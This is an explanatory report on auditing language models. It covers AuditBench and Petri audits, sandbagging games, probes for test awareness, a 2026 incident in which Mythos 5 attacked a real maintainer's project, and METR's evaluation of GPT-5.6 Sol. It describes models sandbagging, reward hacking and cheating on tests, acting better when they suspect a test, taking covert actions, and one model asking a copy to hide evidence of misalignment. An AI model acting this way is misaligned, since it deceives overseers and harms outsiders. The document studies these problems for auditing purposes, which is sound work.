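The agent often made poor use of its tools. In two-thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When it could prefill the model's replies, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. The scaffolded versions removed the need for these decisions, which helps explain why they did so much better with the same basic techniques.

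Misleading output could also divert the agent from a search that would have worked. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time on those. Agents that read the Petri summaries sent the audited model only about a third as many questions as agents without them, and half of them tested ideas taken from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Petri made some behaviours easier to find. With it, the agent found the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 without it. But the agent found a concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 audits with Petri, compared with 60 without it.

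The agent sometimes failed to reach the right hypothesis even when it had good evidence. One model wrote code that merely reproduced the expected test results and presented it as a full solution. The sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation continued. The Petri summaries described exactly this, but the agent attributed it to flattery.

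### What an outsider can copy

Sheshadri and colleagues class the three winning tools as black-box because they need no access to a model's internals, but many customers still could not use them. Some current Claude and Gemini models no longer accept prefilled replies. Chat interfaces also add hidden markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Customers can't remove these markers or stop halfway through the user's turn, so they can't have the model write the user's message or continue plain text. For an auditor with an ordinary account, the relevant success rate may therefore be the 35.5% for chat alone.

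An auditor of an open-weight model can use all three tools. For a closed model, the provider could give a named auditor an endpoint that accepts unformatted text, without exposing the weights.

Any customer can copy the scaffolding by having a second model write a hundred varied messages instead of prefills, and then giving the auditor all the replies to read together. *AuditBench* did not test this version, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from sending many inputs and how much from the unusual formats. The formats did not help when the agent had to use them by itself, which suggests that the number and variety of inputs matter. But the very high scores on document-trained models suggest that the formats matter too.

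The ranking of tools may also change with a stronger auditor. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, is far less capable than the best models of late 2026, and its poor decisions caused much of the tool-to-agent gap. A better agent might use prefilling well without scaffolding. It might also extract more from noisy white-box output, which would reduce the black-box tools' lead. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that scaffolding may matter less as agents improve.

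A later study, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), used the benchmark's models to test a different approach, which fine-tunes the suspect model to bring the behaviour out. The study first checked whether 13 of the models clearly had their intended behaviours. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B, the control. Only seven passed, and the method worked on all seven. The other six are a reason to interpret low success rates in general cautiously, because an auditor may miss a behaviour that the model rarely shows.

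### Automated audits with Petri

Anthropic's Petri automates the search by conversing with the model, and it does not need a planted behaviour. The person running Petri writes a short instruction describing a situation or behaviour of interest. An auditor model turns this into a scenario and plays every part except that of the model under test, which includes writing the simulated user's messages and the results of any tool calls. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it for various kinds of misbehaviour. *Petri*, the announcement of the original release, reports that the UK AI Security Institute used an early version to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

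*AuditBench* may understate what Petri can do, because the researchers used Petri's 106 default instructions. Most of these concern opportunities for serious sabotage, which have little in common with most of the planted behaviours. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's internal version of Petri in a blind game with five models. Two were harmless. The other three had learned to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but had not been trained to hide it. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations from some 700 instructions. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs, and got all five right.

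Petri's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, the judge had almost always flagged the incriminating conversations, including some in which the model said outright that it intended to sabotage. But this evidence was lost in the overall summaries because all five models also misbehaved in many minor ways. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. An outsider who runs Petri should do the same, since a reassuring average can hide a few very serious conversations. The researcher also had some suspicion of the two harmless models, but put the chance that either was a saboteur below 50%.

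The scores also depend heavily on what the auditor model knows. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested how Grok 4.5 and the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash behave as coding agents. They used two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 itself, both much stronger than those in *AuditBench*. One behaviour they tested for was reward hacking, in which the agent uses an unintended workaround to "complete" an impossible task. Judges scored each conversation from 1 to 10, and each average covers about 20 conversations.

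When Grok 4.5 could build its scenarios from a real codebase, the average score for reward hacking fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one audited model and from 3.9 to 1.8 for the other. Giving the auditor transcripts of the audited model's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the score in all four pairings of auditor and model, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that increase remained when the auditor received only the abstract of the benchmark's paper, apparently because the abstract gave it a better idea of how to provoke the behaviour and the record of what the model had done added little. Neither the codebase nor the transcripts had a consistent effect on scores for harmful compliance and sycophancy, the other two behaviours in the study.

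A Petri score is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model misbehaves in real use. A high score shows that the behaviour can occur and comes with a transcript to examine, but a low score may only mean that the auditor did not think of the right scenario. Slater and colleagues recommend careful pilot runs for this reason. In their tests of harmful compliance, requests from one commercial auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, were often refused as a possible cybersecurity risk, so they had to leave its results out of the analysis.

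Invented scenarios can also look artificial, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, a problem the next section covers. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts from the transcript of a real coding session and has the audited model continue it. Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri* describes Dish, an add-on for Petri that runs the tests with the system prompt and surrounding software that the model has in real use. An outsider needs the provider's help to do this for a closed product whose system prompt is secret. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation, now develops Petri.

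### How far planted behaviours can be trusted

Planting a behaviour makes an audit easy to score, but it can leave clues that a natural tendency would not. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations, so a fault that develops gradually over a long training run may be harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results on planted behaviours can vary widely with the training method, and that a tool's benefit may not carry over to natural behaviours.

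Planting a behaviour can also have unintended side effects. In their first set of models, Sheshadri and colleagues found that many of those trained with KTO did not stop at the end of a reply and went on to invent the user's next message. In the worst case, this happened in 66.3% of replies to a set of test prompts. The cause was a mistake in the training data, so they corrected it, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. If they had missed the fault, an auditor could have used it to spot the altered models without learning anything about the planted behaviour.

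Two other results show limits on what queries can find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) report that query-based audits of models with a secret loyalty found nothing unless the auditors already knew whom the model favoured, although inspecting the training data did flag the problem. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and others proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method of querying can find certain planted flaws.

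## Finding out whether a model behaves differently when tested

The searches in the previous section assume that a model behaves during an audit as it does in ordinary use. But a model may recognise that it is being audited, which researchers call evaluation awareness whether or not the model mentions it. It might then score badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or follow rules that it would break with real customers. Text access is especially weak here because the auditor's only evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere is how it behaves under test.

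*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the problem formally. A model takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid x, r)$, where $x$ is the input and $r$ is the setting, either a test or real use. The auditor sees the model only in the test setting. Two models that act alike in tests but differently in real use therefore produce the same evidence, however many tests the auditor runs.

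How much an auditor can learn from a model passing tests depends on how often the model mistakes a test for real use, and the auditor can't learn that rate from the passes. Suppose the auditor starts by thinking there is a 10% chance that the model behaves well only when tested. If such a model recognises every test, it passes them all, just as a sound model would, so after 1,000 passes the auditor's estimate should still be 10%. If it instead mistakes one test in ten for real use, independently each time, and misbehaves whenever it does, it would pass 50 tests in a row only about 0.5% of the time. A run of 50 passes should then lower the estimate to about 0.06%.

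Sandbagging is also hard to detect because an evaluator can only recognise underperformance by comparing the model's performance with its real ability, which may be unknown (*Propensities Please*, 2026).

### Five models, two of them sandbagging

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published an auditing game about this problem, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which scored well below their ability on at least one test. The red team could prove that the ability was there because it had a password that restored the sandbaggers' performance, which the auditors didn't have. The other three models were harmless. Some models of both kinds also had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The five tests covered reasoning, programming, hacking challenges, graduate-level science and noughts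 and crosses.

A blue team of auditors had to decide which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. In phase one, the team had 160 person-hours and the models' weights. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and train probes, but it could not fine-tune the models or use gradients. In phase two, it had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. To win, the team had to assign each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each harmless model at most 50%.

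| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one of the five models correctly in phase one and two in phase two, both below the average of two and a half expected from coin tosses. In phase two it caught Cedar and cleared Maple, but reversed its correct phase-one verdict on Oak. Taylor and colleagues think the team exaggerated its probabilities to meet the winning conditions, so the probabilities are better read as verdicts than as measured confidence.

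Most of the mistakes in phase one came from black-box evidence. An automated reader of Baobab's science answers flagged the model's score of 49.9% as a sign that it was aiming for about 50%. Yew was a copy of the small trusted model that the team had for comparison, with extra layers that changed nothing. Because Yew looked larger, the team expected more from it and read ordinary incompetence, such as repeating a command that had already failed, as deliberate. Cedar's transcripts contained nothing suspicious, and the team reported being confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

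Changing the prompt was no more reliable. The team gave the models worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, looking for a surprising jump in a score. This led them to correctly suspect Oak, which improved by 8 percentage points on the hacking challenges. But harmless models often improved as much as sandbaggers did, sometimes with prompts that had nothing to do with the task.

Black-box methods had done better in a 40-hour trial game, in which the red team made little effort to win. The auditors caught one of the two sandbaggers by reading transcripts, moderately suspected the other, and accused none of the harmless models. So text access may be enough to catch a clumsy sandbagger, but the main game is closer to a test against a developer who wants to deceive the evaluator.

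The probes did better than the transcripts. The team trained them on activations from true and false statements that each model made while playing an honest or a dishonest character. The probes correctly gave Cedar clearly raised deception scores on many tests. But they also gave high scores to double negatives, which have nothing to do with deception, and wrongly raised suspicion of Maple because the team had compared it with too narrow a sample of ordinary conversation. They didn't work at all on Oak, which the team discovered when it told Oak to underperform and the scores did not rise. Because of these problems, the team gave the probes little weight, even on Cedar.

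### What one correct example restored

In phase two the blue team fine-tuned the suspect model on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a problem from a test, then ran the test again. The reasoning is that a small change is enough to make a model use an ability it already has, but a model that lacks the ability can't learn much from one example.

On every test where Cedar was sandbagging, this training raised its score above the level that the password restored. The team had no time to try it on Oak's hacking challenges. The team trained Oak on examples from other tests, saw no improvement on hacking, and decided that Oak was probably harmless. After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on one hacking example, which raised its score by about 35 points. One correct demonstration of the right task had therefore restored full performance in both sandbaggers.

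Restoring an ability is easier than proving a model was hiding it. Harmless models improved too, Baobab by 10 points on the science questions and the trusted comparison model on some of the reasoning tasks. Oak's gain was also much larger than the 13 points its password restored, so the example must have taught it something besides undoing the sandbagging. Part of the gain may be luck, because the team trained for many rounds and kept the version that scored highest on the test. An evaluator who sees a 10-point rise can't tell from its size whether the model had been holding back.

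For many purposes, the evaluator doesn't need to know why a model scored low before fine-tuning. If the question is whether the model could help someone attack a computer network, the score after fine-tuning is what matters. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers fine-tune a model on the kind of task being tested before measuring dangerous abilities. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning on a few correct demonstrations as a strong way to recover hidden ability and the most widely adopted one.

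For detecting sandbagging, permission to fine-tune may matter more than access to the internals. The blue team had the weights throughout phase one and was still wrong about four models, while the method that worked needs only a fine-tuning interface that accepts examples. The comparison is imperfect because phase two also gave the team more time, and a team that trusted its probes would have suspected Cedar earlier. Even so, OpenAI's withdrawal of self-serve fine-tuning removes the tool that worked best in this game.

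Fine-tuning may work less well on a model that sandbags for reasons of its own than on these models, which Taylor and colleagues trained directly to sandbag. Such a model could perform well on the training examples to avoid further changes and continue to underperform elsewhere. But a model that has to work out when to sandbag, as these did not, might reveal this in its chain of thought. We can't estimate a detection rate from the game, because it had only one blue team and both sandbaggers came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B. The tests also had clear right answers, whereas for open-ended research there may be nobody who can write the correct demonstrations for fine-tuning.

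Fine-tuning also helps answer only questions about ability. An auditor who wants to know whether a model would sabotage its user's work can't train it on an example of sabotage, because that would teach the behaviour the auditor is testing for. To learn what a model tends to do, the auditor has to find out whether it detected the test and whether that changed its behaviour.

### Asking the model whether it is in a test

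An auditor with only text access can measure how well a model tells tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) show a model a transcript and ask up to five questions about it, such as whether the conversation was meant to accomplish a task or to measure performance. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test.

Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models could distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest release in each family of closed models did best. Asking a model about tests may make it more suspicious of every transcript, but a uniform rise in suspicion doesn't change the ranking of the transcripts, and therefore the AUROC.

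The choice of transcripts and questions affects the result. Models rated conversations written by Claude as more natural than those written by GPT or Gemini models, and the writer's identity accounted for 11% of the variation in scores on real conversations. Questions that worked well on one model could work badly on another, lowering the AUROC by up to 0.08. An auditor who compares two models with one fixed set of questions may therefore mistake the effect of a badly chosen question for a difference between the models.

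These figures measure how well a model can recognise a test when asked. It probably couldn't do much better unprompted. The figures don't show that the model considers whether it is being tested during a task, or that it acts on this. They also assume that the model answers honestly, which Li and colleagues did not test. A model that hides other abilities could hide this one too.

### What models write about tests in their reasoning

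Reading the chain of thought gives more direct evidence, because the model may mention there that it suspects a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose stated awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

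If a model remarks that it may be being tested, that doesn't prove the suspicion changed its behaviour. To examine whether such suspicion affects behaviour, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to edit the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports how often o3 then took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule.

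| Change to o3's reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| Removing thoughts about being tested | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Inserting thoughts about being tested | 24.5% | 18.6% |

The two changes moved behaviour in opposite directions, which is good evidence that thoughts about being tested affected it. Without those thoughts, o3 acted covertly about 24% of the time in both comparisons. With them, the rate was 13% or 19%, depending on whether the model had written the thoughts itself. If a model keeps remarking on the test, a clean result probably understates how often it would misbehave elsewhere. o3 still misbehaved fairly often when its reasoning mentioned a test, so the remaining covert actions are also informative.

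An ordinary customer can't repeat this experiment on the leading closed models. The experimenter has to read the raw chain of thought, rewrite it, and let the model continue from the new version, but the commercial interfaces return summaries or sealed blocks.

The absence of a remark in the chain of thought is much weaker evidence than a remark, particularly if training has discouraged the model from writing certain things. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Someone reading only the reasoning could not tell which had happened. An auditor who relies on the chain of thought should therefore ask the developer whether any part of training rewarded or penalised its content, since this can't be determined from the transcripts.

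### Recognition that stays out of the text

A model's activations can contain signs that it recognizes a test, even if it never says so in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* trained probes to separate test prompts from ordinary ones, and in all six models the best layer gave an AUROC above 0.7, so the activations do contain information that distinguishes the two. But test prompts often differ from ordinary ones in format, and a probe could reach that score by detecting, say, multiple-choice questions, even if the model had not inferred from the format that it was being tested.

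Anthropic checked whether Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models of early 2026, recognized tests without saying so. According to Apollo Research, the model voiced awareness of being tested at a rate of 0.8%, while probes and a tool that translates activations into text found unspoken awareness at 6.5%. If the internal readings are right, someone reading only the model's reasoning would have missed about eight cases for every one they found.

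*AuditBench* tested activation oracles, which are one kind of tool for describing a model's activations in text. Another kind, the natural language autoencoder, adds a check on the description. An autoencoder compresses its input and then rebuilds it. Here, one model compresses the activations into a text description, and a second tries to reconstruct them from that text alone. A good reconstruction means the description kept much of the information. Using this method, Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time where the model had never mentioned it.

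The 6.5% and 16% come from different tools and analyses, so the difference between them isn't a trend. Each tool can also be wrong, because the describing model is a language model that may fill a gap with a plausible guess. Even when the reconstruction is good, some phrases in the description may be inaccurate, and a phrase about testing could come from the subject of the conversation. An auditor can check for such errors by running the tool on real conversations, where claims that the model suspects a test should be rare.

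Evaluators can use steering to test whether a model's recognition that it is being tested affects its behaviour. Anthropic suppressed the directions linked to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview while the models took its safety tests. Apollo Research reports that certain kinds of misaligned behaviour then increased somewhat. This agrees with the o3 experiment, and steering also covers recognition that the model leaves out of its reasoning. As in the bias audits, the evaluator should check that a random change of the same size doesn't have the same effect.

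A probe's reading also doesn't always predict how a model behaves. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned open-weight models so that probes could no longer easily detect which setting a model was in. In some cases, the misbehaviour that depended on the setting disappeared along with the probe's signal. In others, including models that wrote insecure code after a trigger, the misbehaviour faded while a probe could still detect the setting. A high probe score therefore doesn't show that a model acts on the information, and a low score may only mean that the information is in a form a simple probe can't read.

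Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to monitor models in production. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that translating internal activity into text is proving workable, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. An outside auditor with the same access should treat their findings as leads to confirm by other means.

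### When newer models attack less

An incident in July 2026 shows how many questions a model's behaviour alone can leave unanswered. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, on hacking challenges with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

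The institute then tested whether other models would do the same. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
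| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 hardly ever attacked, but they also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs and named it as a purpose of the exercise in 45% of answers when the researchers asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment, because the newer models' greater suspicion could also explain it. They could not separate the two explanations even though they had the full chain of thought and had switched off the filters on hacking requests, which is more access than ordinary customers get.

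Awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in real use. A model that believes its targets are simulated may attack because it expects no harm. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret, although the attacks still broke its instructions. Counting every remark about an artificial setting as the same kind of awareness would mix the belief that the targets are simulated with the suspicion that the model's conduct is being tested, which has the opposite effect because it gives the model a reason to behave better.

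The chain of thought revealed a difference between two models with the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but when Opus 5.5 stopped short of an attack, it mainly reasoned that attacking was harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring because it might attack when the obstacles are smaller.

Reasoning can also mislead a reader without containing any deliberate lie. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was simulated, and often for bad reasons. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant to mean that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue the attack. A monitor that accepted the stated reasons would have allowed it.

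Asking the model separately about its limits did not predict its behaviour either. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary that Mythos 5 was working from, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The more evidence they added, the more often the model said, when asked, that an attack would hurt a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample. Adding a section headed "do not attack" reduced attacks to 3 of 25 samples.

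### Making tests look like ordinary use

An outsider who can't suppress a model's awareness of being tested can try to avoid triggering it by making the test more realistic. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, did this with Petri, the automated auditor described in the previous section. At each step, the auditor model drafts four versions of its next move. In each of two rounds, a separate copy of the audited model points out what looks artificial in each draft, and the auditor revises it. The copy then compares the revised drafts in pairs and picks the one that looks most like real use.

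To measure realism, Ahlqvist and colleagues showed the audited model a finished audit beside a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the audit half the time.

| Audited model | Audits judged more realistic, ordinary Petri | With revised moves |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
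| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The method improved results, but all four models still picked out the audit most of the time, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did so nearly always. The method needs only text access, and a variant that used log-probabilities to choose between drafts did about equally well. Both versions rely on honest answers from the audited model about what gives a test away.

When the audits were made more realistic, scores for misbehaviour rose for three of the models and fell for GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues attribute the difference to the scenarios. The revised audits were less blunt and built up more gradually, so Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden in routine work. GPT-5.5's high scores in ordinary audits had come largely from drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator unasked, and the realistic scenarios no longer provoked them. A change in the score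 may therefore come from the change in scenarios, so an auditor can't treat it as a direct measure of how much misbehaviour the model's awareness of being tested had concealed. The audits also drifted from their assigned subject as they became more realistic, especially with GPT-5.5 as the critic.

Making audits realistic also reduces their coverage. On the same budget, the auditor could have run for 235 turns instead of 30, trying several branches of each scenario. The worst branch from these longer searches showed more misbehaviour than the realistic audits did, but looked less like real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest longer searches for finding as much misbehaviour as possible from current models, and realistic audits when auditors worry that a model is gaming the test.

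For coding agents, Ahlqvist and colleagues also tested Dish, the Petri add-on that runs audited models inside real programming tools such as Claude Code. It raised the share of audits judged more realistic from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. Combining Dish with the revised moves worked better than either alone.

Real conversations avoid most of these problems because nobody wrote them as tests. OpenAI's deployment simulations have a new model write the next reply in old conversations. Williams and colleagues found that models in these simulations showed signs of awareness that they were being tested about as often as in live traffic, and far less often than in conventional tests. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the simulations had correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared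 with 54% for deliberately difficult prompts.

An outsider can run a version of this with public conversations, but other models wrote the earlier replies, which may look odd to the model under test. Li and colleagues regenerated the last nine messages of a conversation and found that the original writer still influenced how test-like it seemed. OpenAI reduces this problem by using conversations with its own recent models. Ordinary chats also rarely give a model the chance to do something seriously harmful, such as attacking a software project, so they are a poor way to look for behaviour that needs an unusual opportunity.

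A developer can check how realistic its tests are by comparing them with live traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts how often Beam mentions being tested, both in tests and in live traffic. The rates were similar except in tests where users tried to get around its safeguards, where the model sometimes pointed out what the user was trying to do. An outsider can count these mentions in tests but needs the developer to supply the rate for live traffic. Even a perfect match would cover only what the model writes, and most of the awareness of being tested that Anthropic detected in Mythos Preview never appeared in writing.

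## Getting deeper access for outside auditors

Editing a model's reasoning, steering its activations and comparing its tests with live traffic all require the developer's help. A few outside auditors now get some of that help, on terms they negotiate with each company. One auditor tested an OpenAI model in June 2026 with better access than ordinary customers have, but still could not answer some of its main questions.

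### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, could query the finished GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version with fewer safeguards, and read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its coding software and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. This access is close to AL1, the lowest of Charnock and colleagues' three levels.

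METR tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The calculation fits a curve to the results on tasks of many lengths:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

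The model cheated often, which made the curve hard to fit. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

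| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Smaller differences in success on long tasks can produce a gap this wide. If $\beta$ is 1, for example, horizons of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours correspond to success rates of 41%, 82% and 94% on a 16-hour task. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do, and discarding the attempts that involved cheating leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Any cheating that METR missed counts as success in all three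 rows. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models on software and research tasks, and that it would not make fully automated AI research possible. METR based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so they relied heavily on information from the company being evaluated.

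METR's tests focused on ability, but METR also saw overt misbehaviour, both in its own tests and in incidents that OpenAI reported. It found this reassuring because it reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report these faults, OpenAI would also detect worse ones, such as systematic power-seeking. This inference is fairly weak, because open faults are easier to find than hidden ones. METR says it might worry more if future models misbehaved less, since they might have learned to evade detection. In one of the reported incidents, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

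According to METR, a traditional evaluation before release cannot establish whether a model is behaving better or only getting better at evading the company's monitoring. An evaluator would need deep access to internal systems to find out.

METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its published summary. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

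### Why Casper and colleagues consider queries insufficient

Casper and colleagues had made the general case for deeper access two years earlier. They start from the fact that an auditor can try only a tiny share of a model's possible inputs. Queries can prove that a failure exists, but no finite number of them can rule one out without further assumptions.

Their next premise is that the auditor's choice of queries shapes the result. A model can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault. It is also hard to study the parts of a system separately using only queries. If a dangerous request fails, the auditor may not know whether the model refused it or a filter blocked it, so they can't judge how the model would behave without the filter.

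Asking the model for its reasons does not solve the problem, because its explanations often do not match its actual reasoning. The experiments on loan applications and drug choices also showed this mismatch.

Casper and colleagues argue that access to internals allows stronger tests. An auditor can use gradients to search for harmful prompts that look like nonsense, which people and query-based searches would be unlikely to try. An auditor can also attack the activations directly, without finding an input that produces them. A model that still behaves well has passed a harder test than a search over prompts. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training has suppressed.

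One of their examples is a model that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who can only query the model can try many conversations and look for flattery. An auditor with access to activations can test whether a classifier can use them to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If it can't, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't treat the two groups differently. This assumes the classifier would find the information in whatever form the model holds it, but a simple probe may miss it.

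The comparisons in earlier sections give this premise mixed support. Fine-tuning exposed sandbagging and probes detected repeated errors where queries had failed, but query-based tools did best in *AuditBench*. An auditor with deeper access can still use every query-based method, but the extra access can make an audit worse if the auditor spends limited time on a weaker tool.

Information about how the developer built the model also helps. Casper and colleagues note that developers may spend weeks or months finding the right fine-tuning settings, which an auditor can reuse. Internal test results indicate where further tests would be most useful, and training data can reveal the source of a fault. The auditing game with the hidden aim supports this well, since samples of the training data probably mattered more there than the weights.

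They conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, because readers can't interpret the results without knowing it, and that stricter audits need more access. They consider white-box access and thorough information about development necessary but not sufficient for a rigorous audit. They also warn that a weak audit can do harm by creating unwarranted trust in the model, and that customary black-box auditing may become the legal norm. Google had taken the opposite position in 2021 while lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs.

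### Objections and proposed safeguards

Developers worry most about leaks. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any safeguards, and a competitor could copy the training methods. Even without stealing the weights, an attacker could make use of an auditor's account on a version with fewer safeguards. Audits also take up staff time, often just before a release, when the same people are busiest. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers are also reluctant because a deeper audit might expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to legal liability.

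An interface can let auditors run code on a model without giving them its weights. For example, an auditor might submit a program that trains a probe, and the developer would run it and return the results. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which the auditor develops the test with complete access to a mock model and mock data, then submits it to run on the real ones.

The difficulty is deciding which results are safe to return. Suppose one step of the model multiplies a list of 4,096 activations $a$ by a table of weights $W$, and the interface returns both $a$ and the product $Wa$. An auditor could collect 4,096 linearly independent lists as the columns of a matrix $A$, put the corresponding products in a matrix $B$, and compute

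$$W = BA^{-1}$$

which recovers the whole table. An interface that returned only the probe's scores would leak much less. Casper and colleagues therefore propose a process through which a developer can object to a particular request and have someone adjudicate the dispute. They regard the design of an interface that is flexible, comprehensive and secure as an open problem.

A secure enclave, the same kind of hardware that can prove to customers which model is answering them, could let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the tests. The developer would load the encrypted weights, the auditor would load encrypted tests, and the hardware would release only agreed results. Because the developer would never see the tests, it could not train the model to pass them. The two sides would still have to decide which results were safe to release.

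The developer can also have auditors work on its machines at its own offices. Casper and colleagues compare this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, visit nuclear facilities. They take their legal model from financial auditing, where contracts, training and regulators enforce confidentiality and limit conflicts of interest. They argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. Even if that is true, each auditor is one more person who could leak something.

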